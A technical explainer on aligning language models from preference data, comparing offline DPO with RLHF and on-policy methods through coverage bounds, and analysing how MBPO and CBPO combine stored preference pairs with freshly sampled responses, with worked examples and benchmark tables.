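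A real language model gives no response a probability of zero, so the divergence is finite. If the reference model wrote response 3 once in a million attempts, the faulty policy's divergence would be 1.07, compared with 0.08 for the optimal policy. No judge has rated response 3, so it might also be very bad. In a simulation with 500 unrelated responses, Song and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on 10,000 pairs drawn from half of them, and the average probability of the other half rose.

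### Bounded rewards and samples from the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can start from the same stored pairs and avoid this failure. The best policy for a reward model $\hat r$ fitted to them is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. If the reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the exponential is finite, and a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. Suppose instead that the reference model writes response 3 once in a million attempts, and that the reward model wrongly gives it the maximum reward of 1. With $\beta=1$, its probability rises only to about 2.7 in a million. In general, Song and colleagues prove that

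$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Training reaches this policy only if it can measure the divergence, which is an average over the policy's own responses. If the policy starts to produce response 3, that response will appear among the samples, incur a large penalty and become less likely. DPO computes log-ratios only for stored responses, so its loss does not counteract a drift toward response 3. Song and colleagues' algorithm, HyPO, adds unlabelled samples from the policy to DPO to counteract this drift.

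The reward must be bounded, because a reward model that gave response 3 an unlimited reward would cause the same failure. This assumption is realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. But the guarantee weakens as $\beta$ falls. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, it allows a divergence of up to 40.

### The two performance bounds

Let $J$ be the penalised objective under the true reward and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy. Song and colleagues prove

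$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}\big),\quad \varepsilon=\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ are the average squared errors of the learned rewards on responses from the reference model. For DPO, the policy's log-ratios imply the learned reward. The DPO bound assumes global coverage, while the RLHF bound assumes coverage only within the KL ball but also requires a bounded reward model and a policy that fully optimises the penalised objective. Both results assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges' preferences and that true rewards are bounded.

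The coverage constants appear because a reward can be accurate on average for the reference model's responses but wrong for those the trained policy favours. The constants limit how much the shift from one set of responses to the other can magnify the reward error. If the two reward errors are equal, the RLHF bound is never worse than the DPO bound and may be much better.

Part of DPO's failure comes from its loss rather than from the stored data, since not every method that uses only stored pairs fails this way. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the logarithm $\log z$ in DPO's score with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This adds a penalty that grows with the ratio itself. The policy with a ratio of 20,000 has a KL divergence of 0.9, but its average ratio over its own responses is about 2,000. Under the paper's assumptions,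 the dataset needs to cover only the policy one hopes to match, and the amount of data needed depends on how well it does so.

### What the bounds leave unexplained

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers what can be identified from the data, but not how hard it is to optimise the model. HyPO controls the divergence with fresh samples but still performs worse than full reinforcement learning, so controlling the divergence cannot be the only benefit of full reinforcement learning. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than the reward implied by a policy.

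Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training directly on preference pairs and training through a reward model have the same optimum if optimisation is exact and the policy and reward model can represent the same rewards. Yet in their summarisation experiments with small models, DPO on fresh responses beat DPO on the stored pairs, even with the same kind of penalty and the same number of updates.

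They attribute the gap to judging being simpler than writing. A reward model may learn a simple rule from fewer comparisons than a policy needs to learn how to write. Sampling then finds a policy that does well under that rule. To test this, they limited summaries to two words, which made writing almost as simple as judging, and fresh sampling gained only about one percentage point. They also tried rewarding summaries for sharing words with a particular human-written one. Applying that rule requires knowing the human-written summary, and a model that knows it could also write it. Fresh sampling brought no gain with this reward. These results support their explanation for summarisation, but do not rule out that coverage also contributes on other tasks.

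### How a batch can improve the next one

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, whereas *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* examines how it changes as the generator changes. The 2026 paper analyses on-policy DPO, in which the current policy generates each batch of $n$ pairs and the reference model stays fixed.

The analysis describes each response by $d$ numerical features and assumes that a policy's log-ratios to the initial model are linear in them, apart from a constant for each prompt. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the optimal ones after $k$ rounds. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient among policies within distance $r$ of the optimum, measured by how much the features vary in each policy's responses. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the problem, one round gives

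$$r_{k+1}^2\lesssim\frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

A policy closer to the optimum generates more informative pairs, which bring the next policy closer still. As an illustration, suppose $C(r)=e^{2r}$, a crude upper limit from the paper, where $r$ is the distance from the optimum, and the batch size makes $r_{k+1}^2=0.01\,C(r_k)$. Five rounds then reduce a starting distance of 3 to 2.01, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11. If the initial model generated all five batches, the distance would fall only to 0.90 by the same formula, and reaching 0.11 would take about 315 batches.

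The paper proves a lower bound for every method that learns only from the initial model's pairs, and an upper bound for on-policy DPO. If the starting distance can be as large as $R$, the total numbers of pairs needed to come within distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum are roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

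The initial model's poor coverage multiplies the number of stored pairs needed for a given precision, but with fresh pairs it multiplies only a logarithmic term. With fresh pairs and a large enough batch, the distance shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a limit set by the batch size, whereas the offline error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Under a further condition on $C$, the best schedule uses large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

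Rates in this literature depend on what $\varepsilon$ measures. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that an offline method needs a number of pairs proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ if the data have good coverage. In that result, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in the penalised objective, which grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the result does not contradict the lower bound.

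The advantage of fresh pairs also depends on a judge whose labels follow the true preferences. With any other judge, the policy converges to that judge's preferences. The theorem therefore applies less directly when the labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

The paper's experiments are consistent with the theory. Three on-policy rounds raised a Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 39.8, then 43.2, then 45.4, while three passes over fixed pairs reached 41.3. The experiments measured win rates and rewards, not coverage, so they don't show that coverage caused the difference.

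### When the policy never finds the good response

Even on-policy DPO needs roughly $C(R)$ pairs before this improvement can begin. If the initial model almost never writes a good response, its samples contain nothing for a judge to reward. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how severe this can be in a case with only two responses. For small $\beta$, there is a substantial chance that every policy from online DPO stays well short of the optimum for

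$$T=\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds, with one labelled pair per round. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A small $\beta$ lets the optimal policy favour a response that the reference model hardly ever gives, and online DPO may not sample that response even once. DPO on initial-model responses fails for the same reason. Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that moves probability away from responses the reference model already writes.

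Pairs written by a stronger model can supply the missing response. The offline lower bound then depends on the coverage of the model that wrote the data, which may be much better than the initial model's. This would fit Sun and colleagues' finding that Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback at first and more from its own responses later, although they did not measure coverage.

Stored responses can also be chosen to complement fresh ones. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proposes drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training. The fixed half uses prompts and responses chosen to minimize the largest uncertainty about any response. Under the linear assumption, two rounds are enough, and the number of pairs, about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, no longer depends on the initial model's coverage.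 But the method requires known features and a calculation for every prompt, and the paper's experiments do not include it.

In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), the first batch comes from the reference model and the second from a policy fitted to the first batch. Coverage then adds a fixed number of pairs to the total instead of multiplying the number needed for a given precision. This result, too, depends on the reference model covering the relevant responses.

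### Using stored pairs to save preference queries

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, use stored pairs to reduce the number of preference queries, which are requests for a judge to label a fresh pair. Unlike the similarly named HyPO, their algorithm, HPO, collects new preference labels during training.

In round $t$ of HPO, the current policy writes one response and a second policy, built from earlier versions, writes another. A judge picks the better one, and the pair joins all the fresh pairs collected so far, $\mathcal D_{\text{on}}$. The algorithm then draws $\gamma$ pairs at random from the stored dataset, $\mathcal D_{\text{off}}$, and fits the next policy by minimising

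$$-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal D_{\text{on}}\cup\mathcal D_{\text{off}}^{\gamma}}\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(y_w)-s_\pi(y_l)\big)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_{\text{opt}}}\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\mathcal D_{\text{off}}^{\gamma}$ is the random draw and $s_\pi$ is the DPO score. The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss, in which a stored pair counts exactly as much as a fresh one. The second sum is XPO's exploration term, applied to responses from the second policy. With $\gamma=500$, stored pairs make up 83% of the pairs in round 100, half in round 500 and a quarter in round 1,500. With $\gamma=0$, the algorithm is XPO.

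Bose and colleagues' general bound depends on how often the policy can still meet responses whose rewards it misjudges. Stored pairs reduce that number, but a very large $\gamma$ can hinder exploration and weakens another part of the bound. The benefit is easiest to see when rewards are linear in $d$ known features. If $\gamma$ is proportional to the number of queries $T$, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\tilde O\!\left(R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}\right).$$

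$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of directions in feature space for which the stored pairs provide too little information, because the two responses in each pair hardly differ in those directions. The policy has to explore only these directions with fresh queries.

Bose and colleagues prove that methods using only one source have an error on the hardest problems of at least order $\sqrt{d^2/n}$ after $n$ stored pairs or $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ after $T$ fresh queries. The hybrid bound scales better whenever $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is well below $d$. If there are 100 features and the stored pairs leave 20 directions poorly explored, the scaling implies a fifth as many queries. A dataset may help even if no offline method could learn a good policy from it, provided it leaves only a few directions to explore. The stored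 responses do not have to be good either, since comparisons between mediocre responses also give information about the features.

However, the comparison favours the hybrid method because its bound depends on the particular dataset, while the lower bounds describe the hardest cases. If the stored pairs cover nothing useful, $d_{\text{hyb}}=d$ and the advantage disappears. The hybrid bound also contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is 7.4 for a maximum reward of 1 and about 22,000 for a maximum of 5. The result therefore describes how the number of queries grows, but doesn't guarantee a saving for a given model and budget.

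*Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) studies the same tradeoff in general reinforcement learning, where rewards are numbers instead of preferences. In its formula for the reward lost during learning, $N_0$ stored samples with coverage coefficient $C$ count as much as $N_0/C$ fresh ones. With $C=20$, 10,000 stored samples count as much as 500 fresh ones. Stored data that cover the best policy help most with the quality of the final policy, but data from worse policies can still reduce the reward lost during learning.

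HPO assumes that stored and fresh labels follow the same preferences. If a less reliable judge produced the stored labels, giving both equal weight may be a mistake. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) accounts for this in a simpler setting. It models the competence of the rater who labelled the stored pairs, then uses those pairs to start online learning.

### From linear rewards to language models

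Bose and colleagues tested HPO only on an artificial problem with 500 possible responses and 100 features. With 500 stored pairs, it came closer to the optimum than purely online methods that had seen the same total number of pairs. The policies in the experiment were built to be linear in the true features, so it tests the theory in a setting where the theory's main assumption holds.

That assumption lets a learner infer the value of a response it has never seen. In another simulation, Song and colleagues gave 100 responses 16 features each and collected pairs from only 50 of them. Both DPO and online training raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In their simulation with 500 unrelated responses, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. Real language models lie somewhere between these cases. They generalise from one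 response to another, which helps explain why DPO often works without near-global coverage. But their internal features also change during training, so no fixed list of features determines their log-probabilities, and developers cannot directly calculate $d_{\text{hyb}}$ or $C(R)$ for them.

The on-policy and hybrid theorems also assume that the model can represent the optimal policy, that training finds the best fit to each dataset, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theorems support keeping both sources when the stored pairs cover useful responses that the policy seldom writes, but they do not determine the best proportion for a real model. HPO combines the sources by making every fresh response part of a labelled pair, so its guarantee does not extend to GRPO's groups of scored responses.

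## How can a policy-gradient loss take in a chosen and a rejected response?

Stored pairs and groups of scored responses come in different formats. Developers have reconciled them in four main ways.

- They can turn fresh responses into labelled pairs, add these to the stored pairs and train on all of them with one pairwise loss, as HPO and *SIMPLEMIX* do.
- They can keep two losses and add them, for example as $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, with the GRPO term on fresh groups and the DPO term on stored pairs. They then have to choose the coefficient $\lambda$.
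- They can give the two stored responses rewards, treat them as a group of two and train on every group with the same policy-gradient loss.
- They can compute a target for each response's log-probability and fit the policy to these targets by minimising a squared error, as Cheng and colleagues do.

A policy-gradient loss, such as GRPO, raises or lowers the log-probability of each response according to its reward. A stored pair lacks only numerical rewards, which a developer can assign. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* does this in MBPO, a method for training vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

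### The MBPO loss

Vision-language models sometimes give a likely-sounding answer without using the image. MBPO's stored pairs are meant to correct this. The chosen response comes from an existing instruction dataset. To make the rejected response, MBPO alters the image slightly, in the direction that most reduces the model's probability of giving the chosen response, and then has the model answer the same question about the altered image. In one example, the chosen response describes a dog leaning out of a car window, and the rejected response describes the dog riding in a stroller.

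The fresh responses answer multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The current policy writes 16 responses to each question, and a verifier checks the option letter or the "yes" or "no" against the known answer. A correct response earns a reward of 2 and an incorrect one earns 0. The developers assign the same rewards to the stored pairs, 2 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. Training then maximises

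$$\mathcal J_{\mathrm{MBPO}}=\frac1B\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{off}}}\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{2}\ell_{ij}+\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{on}}}\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\ell_{ij}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right\},$$

$$\ell_{ij}=\min\!\big(\rho_{ij}A_{ij},\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{ij},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_{ij}\big),\qquad \rho_{ij}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{ij}\mid x_i)}.$$

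A batch of $B$ examples contains $N_{\mathrm{off}}$ stored pairs and $N_{\mathrm{on}}$ questions with fresh responses, drawn at random from the combined data. Here $x_i$ is the question with its image, and $G=16$. Both sums use the same clipped term $\ell$ and differ only in the group size and the origin of the responses. The last term is the KL penalty, with $\beta=0.1$. Estimating this penalty on text that the policy did not generate raises further problems.

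The advantages $A$ come from the usual GRPO formula. The rewards in a stored pair have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the chosen response has an advantage of +1 and the rejected one has −1. Rewards of 1 and 0, or of 100 and 0, would give the same advantages. As in DPO, the pair therefore indicates only which response is preferred, not by how much.

In a fresh group, the advantages depend on how many responses are correct. For example, one question asks which tennis stroke a woman is playing. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the two models in the study, answered it correctly in 7 of 16 attempts, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.13 and each incorrect one has −0.88. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly 13 times, so the advantages are +0.48 for each correct response and −2.08 for each incorrect one.

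Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of responses, rather than by the full number. This shrinks the advantages in a stored pair from ±1 to ±0.71, but those in a group of 16 by only 3%.

### The first update on a stored pair

At the first update on a batch, the policy is still identical to $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Every ratio equals 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient of $\rho$ is the gradient of the log-probability. Leaving out the KL penalty and the factor $1/B$, a stored pair contributes

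$$\tfrac12\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tfrac12\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

The update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weights.

In the multiplication example, A is chosen and B is rejected. The policy turns a raw score for each response into a probability. One gradient step of size 1 raises A's raw score by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. This changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. C's probability rises slightly because the probabilities must sum to 1.

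The chosen and rejected responses have equal weight when each is treated as a whole, as in the MBPO formula. The original GRPO loss computes a ratio for each token and averages over the length of the response, so if the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 20, each token of the rejected response gets five times as much weight as each token of the chosen one.

Fresh groups have a gradient of the same kind. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, rewrite GRPO for rewards with only two values. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the first-step gradient in the notation used here is

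$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar g^{+}-\bar g^{-}\big),$$

where $\bar g^{+}$ and $\bar g^{-}$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. In a stored pair $p$ is always one half, so the factor is 0.5, the largest value it can have. In a group of 16 with one correct response it is 0.24.

Two responses are enough for a useful group, at least when both are fresh. Wu and colleagues trained with groups of two and kept 98.1% of the performance they got from groups of 16, using an eighth as many responses and about a fifth of the training time. But many fresh pairs give no signal because both responses are correct or both are incorrect. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, only 18% of its pairs contain one of each. A stored pair always contains a contrast because someone selected it to have one.

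### Why the push does not fade

For a single pair, DPO updates the model in the same direction. Apart from the constant $\beta$, it differs only in weighting the update by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ instead of one half.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves the general version of this link. With two-valued rewards and no clipping, the GRPO and DPO gradients are both sums over pairs of responses. Each term is the difference between the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected responses, multiplied by a positive weight. The two methods can weight the pairs differently, so their total gradients on a batch can point in different directions even though their gradients on each pair point in the same direction.

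As the margin grows from 0 to 4, the DPO weight falls from 0.5 to 0.02, while the corresponding factor in MBPO stays at 0.5. It stays constant because $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the latest policy each time a pair comes up, so the ratio starts at 1, and the label fixes the advantages at +1 and −1. MBPO therefore gives the same weight to a pair the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin as to one it orders wrongly. Only the KL penalty restrains the updates more as the policy moves.

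The gradient from a fresh group also shrinks as the policy learns to answer a question. As more of its responses are correct, the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ falls from 0.5 at an even split to 0.3 at 90% correct and to zero at 100%. The group's average estimates how well the policy currently does on that question, whereas the average of a stored pair is always 1, however often the policy writes the chosen response. In MBPO, stored pairs therefore still contribute a gradient after the policy has mastered the question and the gradient from fresh groups has disappeared.

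This could matter because MBPO on stored pairs is similar to the unweighted DPO that degraded text in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, but adds clipping and an explicit KL penalty. A short run reduces the risk because the policy sees each pair only once in a single pass. However, training on early pairs can also widen the margin on later ones, and DPO would then give those later pairs less weight.

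*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) treats the same property of GRPO as a weakness. A response's credit depends on the group's pass rate and not on how far apart the model already scores correct and incorrect responses. The paper's alternative, ConSPO, accounts for this gap and earned consistently higher rewards than GRPO during training. But ConSPO also replaces GRPO's ratio with a length-adjusted log-probability and adds a margin that changes over time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a fading push.

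### What the ratio measures

For a fresh response, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the generator, and $\rho$ is a true importance ratio. For a stored response, MBPO uses the same denominator, although $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ did not generate the text. The chosen responses come from a public dataset. The rejected ones come from the model's answers to altered images, so they too were sampled with different probabilities from those in the denominator. For stored responses, $\rho$ therefore measures only how far the policy has moved since the start of the current batch.

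Suppose another model wrote the multiplication pair, and it gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.1, while the policy gives them 0.2 and 0.5. Dividing the policy's probabilities by the other model's would give ratios of 0.25 for A and 5 for B. MBPO instead starts both ratios at 1, so it does not correct for which model wrote the responses. This example does not show whether such a correction would help.

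Without the correction, the stored pairs do not give an estimate of how the policy's expected reward would change, which is the standard justification for a policy gradient. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, offer another justification, which makes no assumption about the generator. They start from the best policy for a reward with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, measured from the current policy $\pi_t$. For any two responses to the same prompt, that best policy satisfies

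$$\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}\right]=r_w-r_l.$$

They turn this condition into a squared error and take one gradient step from $\pi_t$, where both logarithms are zero. This gives the group-relative gradient, which multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by its reward minus the group average. For a pair with rewards 2 and 0, this is the MBPO direction.

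The derivation also explains why the push does not weaken. With those rewards, the condition requires a gap of $2/\tau$ between the two log-ratios. After one step, the procedure replaces $\pi_t$ with the new policy, and the condition then requires a further gap of $2/\tau$ relative to that policy.

Yao and colleagues warn that the derivation does not guarantee a good final policy. In their counterexample, three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed dataset contains them in proportions of 30%, 60% and 10%. The average reward in the data is 0.58. The push on each action's raw score is its share of the data multiplied by its reward minus this average:

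| Action | Reward | Share of the data | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.3 | −0.174 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.132 |
| Third | 1 | 0.1 | +0.042 |

The second action gains about three times as fast as the third, and the policy converges on it even though the third is better. Weighting each sample by the true importance ratio would remove this dependence on the proportions in the dataset. Similarly, with stored pairs, a response that often appears as the chosen one can gain more than a better response that rarely appears.

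They also tested which part of GRPO keeps training stable on older data, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and grade-school math problems. Performance hardly changed when they removed the importance ratio but kept the rule that stops updates outside the clipping range. When they removed the clipping as well, training collapsed. Their data came from earlier versions of the policy, including the initial model, so the experiment does not show what happens with other models' text.

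In MBPO, clipping may do very little, because it never takes effect if the trainer makes only one update per batch. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) uses this simplification in its analysis of GRPO. The MBPO paper does not report the number of updates per batch. If there are several, clipping would be strict, because the formula uses a ratio for the whole response. When each of 100 tokens becomes only 0.2% more likely, the whole response becomes 22% more likely, which exceeds a 20% limit.

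### A fixed or a moving denominator

Liu and colleagues treated each stored pair as a GRPO group of two, as MBPO does, but kept the initial model in the ratio's denominator throughout training. The ratio then measures the total change since training began, so clipping caps how much of that change the loss rewards, however often the pair is reused. They had to widen the clipping limit from 15% to 50% in this setting.

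They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. For comparison, they collected fresh pairs by sampling eight responses per prompt about every 32 updates and keeping the best and the worst. In another version, which they call humanline, they trained on the stored pairs but moved the denominator to the previous step's policy at every update. In this version, they also clipped each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it entered the loss. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

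| Data and denominator | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs, fixed initial model | 18.1 | 15.5 |
| Stored pairs, moving denominator and extra clipping | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Fresh pairs | 25.0 | 25.1 |

With the fixed denominator, GRPO on stored pairs did no better than DPO. Switching to a moving denominator and adding the clipping closed the gap between stored and fresh pairs for both losses. The moving denominator alone accounted for most of the gain but did not close the gap. A policy-gradient loss can therefore learn a good deal from stored pairs.

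MBPO also moves its denominator, but not in exactly the same way as Liu and colleagues. Their denominator lags one update behind the policy, so the ratio is usually not 1 even when the trainer makes a single update per batch. A version that copied the policy after the update, and much less often, did worse. MBPO also mixes stored pairs and fresh responses within a run, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

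### What MBPO gained from the mixture

MBPO takes both kinds of data from MMSeed-163K, a public collection of 163,000 image-and-text examples. For the stored pairs, it draws 60,000 examples at random, excluding multiple-choice and yes/no questions. It measures how much more likely each answer is with its image than with a blank one, and keeps the 10,000 answers with the largest difference. For the fresh responses, it uses all the multiple-choice and yes/no questions in the collection, about 2,000. One pass through the data involves about 20,000 stored responses and 32,000 fresh ones. With batches of 16 examples, training took around three hours on four H100 processors.

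They compared training on both sources with training on each source alone. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Measure | Base model | Stored pairs only | Fresh responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVet, open-ended questions | 62.2 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| MMStar, questions that require the image | 62.0 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| MME, reasoning | 643.5 | 650.7 | 643.6 | 653.6 |
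| MME, perception | 1680.1 | 1693.5 | 1680.0 | 1690.8 |
| AI2D, science diagrams | 82.6 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.5 |
| MMBench, multiple choice | 83.2 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| MMHal-Bench, score | 3.68 | 3.56 | 3.83 | 3.75 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| CHAIR_S, captions naming an absent object, % (lower is better) | 14.1 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| CHAIR_I, named objects that are absent, % (lower is better) | 6.9 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

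The clearest improvement is in image descriptions, where the share of captions that mention an object not in the image fell from 14.1% to 6.4%. Training on the stored pairs alone achieved most of that reduction, lowering the share to 7.5%. On MMVet, the stored pairs alone lowered the score by 0.9 points and fresh responses alone raised it by 0.8, but using both raised it by 2.2. If this result is reliable, combining the two sources helped more than their separate effects would suggest.

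Combining stored pairs with fresh responses gave the best result on six of the ten measures, including a tie on MMStar. Stored pairs alone did better on MME perception, and fresh responses alone did better on AI2D, MMBench and the MMHal-Bench score. On AI2D and MMBench, the combination scored 0.1 points below the base model.

For Qwen2-VL-7B, combining stored pairs with fresh responses gave the best results on seven measures. MMVet rose from 57.9 to 61.6, compared with 59.8 for stored pairs alone and 61.0 for fresh responses alone. CHAIR_S fell from 10.9 to 7.5. But the combination scored 57.7 on MMStar, lower than either source alone, and its MMHal-Bench hallucination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.35.

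Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so the difference between rates of 0.36 and 0.33 is about three answers. MMStar has 1,500 questions, so a score near 63 has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The tables include no repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

### Did mixing cause the gain?

The combined run had more data than either run it was compared with. With one pass over the data and 16 prompts per batch, stored pairs alone allow about 625 updates, fresh responses alone about 125, and both about 750. Training on fresh responses alone might have done as well with six times as many questions. A fair test would hold the number of updates or the computing time constant.

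The sources also differed in question type. The stored pairs excluded all multiple-choice and yes/no questions, while the fresh responses answered only those. Adding fresh responses therefore also added a new type of task. The combination could have helped because the model practiced on both types, in which case stored responses to both might work equally well. But the results do not simply follow question type. MME consists of yes/no questions, yet training on fresh responses to such questions left Qwen2.5's MME scores almost unchanged and lowered Qwen2's. The same training reduced hallucinated objects in both models' captions.

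The developers could have separated these explanations by storing 16 answers from the initial model to each of the 2,000 closed questions and training on those together with the pairs. If fresh answers still did better, the advantage would come from sampling during training. The developers could also have generated fresh responses to the open-ended questions and scored them with a reward model.

The method of making the rejected responses also affected the results. The appendix reports five ways of altering the images, all tested on Qwen2-VL-7B with stored pairs only. CHAIR_S ranged from 4.5 to 7.8 and MMVet from 57.5 to 60.0. The main experiments used 20 rounds of alteration, the setting that gave 7.8. With five rounds, stored pairs alone reached 4.5, well below the combined run's 7.5, so using fewer rounds improved CHAIR_S more than adding fresh responses did. The five-round setting was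 not better overall, because its MMHal-Bench hallucination rate was worse, at 0.40 against 0.35 for the combined run.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on other public preference datasets gave some of the same gains. With three of the four datasets tested, the model scored 63.7 or 63.8 on MMVet, close to the 64.4 it reached with MBPO's two data sources combined and higher than it scored with either source alone. None of the four reduced CHAIR_S below 9.9, so MBPO's advantage is more convincing for hallucinated objects than for general questions.

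In the appendix, the developers varied only how the images were altered, not the ratio of stored pairs to fresh responses, the strength of the KL penalty or the clipping range. They also did not train with DPO on MBPO's stored pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether the policy-gradient loss uses those pairs better or worse than DPO's loss, whose gradient shrinks as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows.

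## Can all responses be fitted to one target, whoever wrote them?

MBPO's loss raises or lowers the probability of each stored response but sets no level at which to stop. Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization (CBPO), the method of Cheng and colleagues, first calculates a target probability for each response, then fits the policy to these targets by least squares. The calculation is the same whether the response is a stored solution from another model, a response from the initial model, or one the policy has just written.

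### The target and the loss

The target comes from the formula for the best policy under a reward with a KL penalty. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

The reference model supplies the first term when it reads the response, and a verifier supplies the reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ equals the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's own responses, so CBPO estimates it by sampling. Before training, the reference model writes $K$ responses to each prompt, and their average gives $\hat Z(x)$, which then stays fixed. The loss for one response is

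$$\ell(x,y)=\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\hat Z(x)\right]^2.$$

Cheng and colleagues use $\beta=0.2$ and give a correct answer a reward of 1, a readable but wrong answer 0.1 and an unreadable answer 0. In the multiplication example, A and C are correct and B is wrong, so the reference model is right half the time. The exact normaliser is then $0.5e^{5}+0.5e^{0.5}=75.0$, and its logarithm is 4.32.

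| | Response A (correct) | Response B (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Reward divided by $\beta$ | 5 | 0.5 |
| Target log-ratio to the reference model | +0.68 | −3.82 |
| Target probability | 0.396 | 0.011 |
| Loss before training | 0.47 | 14.6 |

B has the larger loss because its probability must fall by a factor of 45, while A's only has to double. On a harder problem, which the reference model solves once in 24 attempts, the starting loss is 8.7 for a correct response and 2.4 for a wrong one. As in GRPO, training pushes up the probability of correct responses more strongly when they are rare.

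The push on a response is proportional to the distance between its log-probability and its target. It shrinks as the policy approaches the target and reverses if the policy overshoots. DPO's push on a pair with a single label weakens but never reverses.

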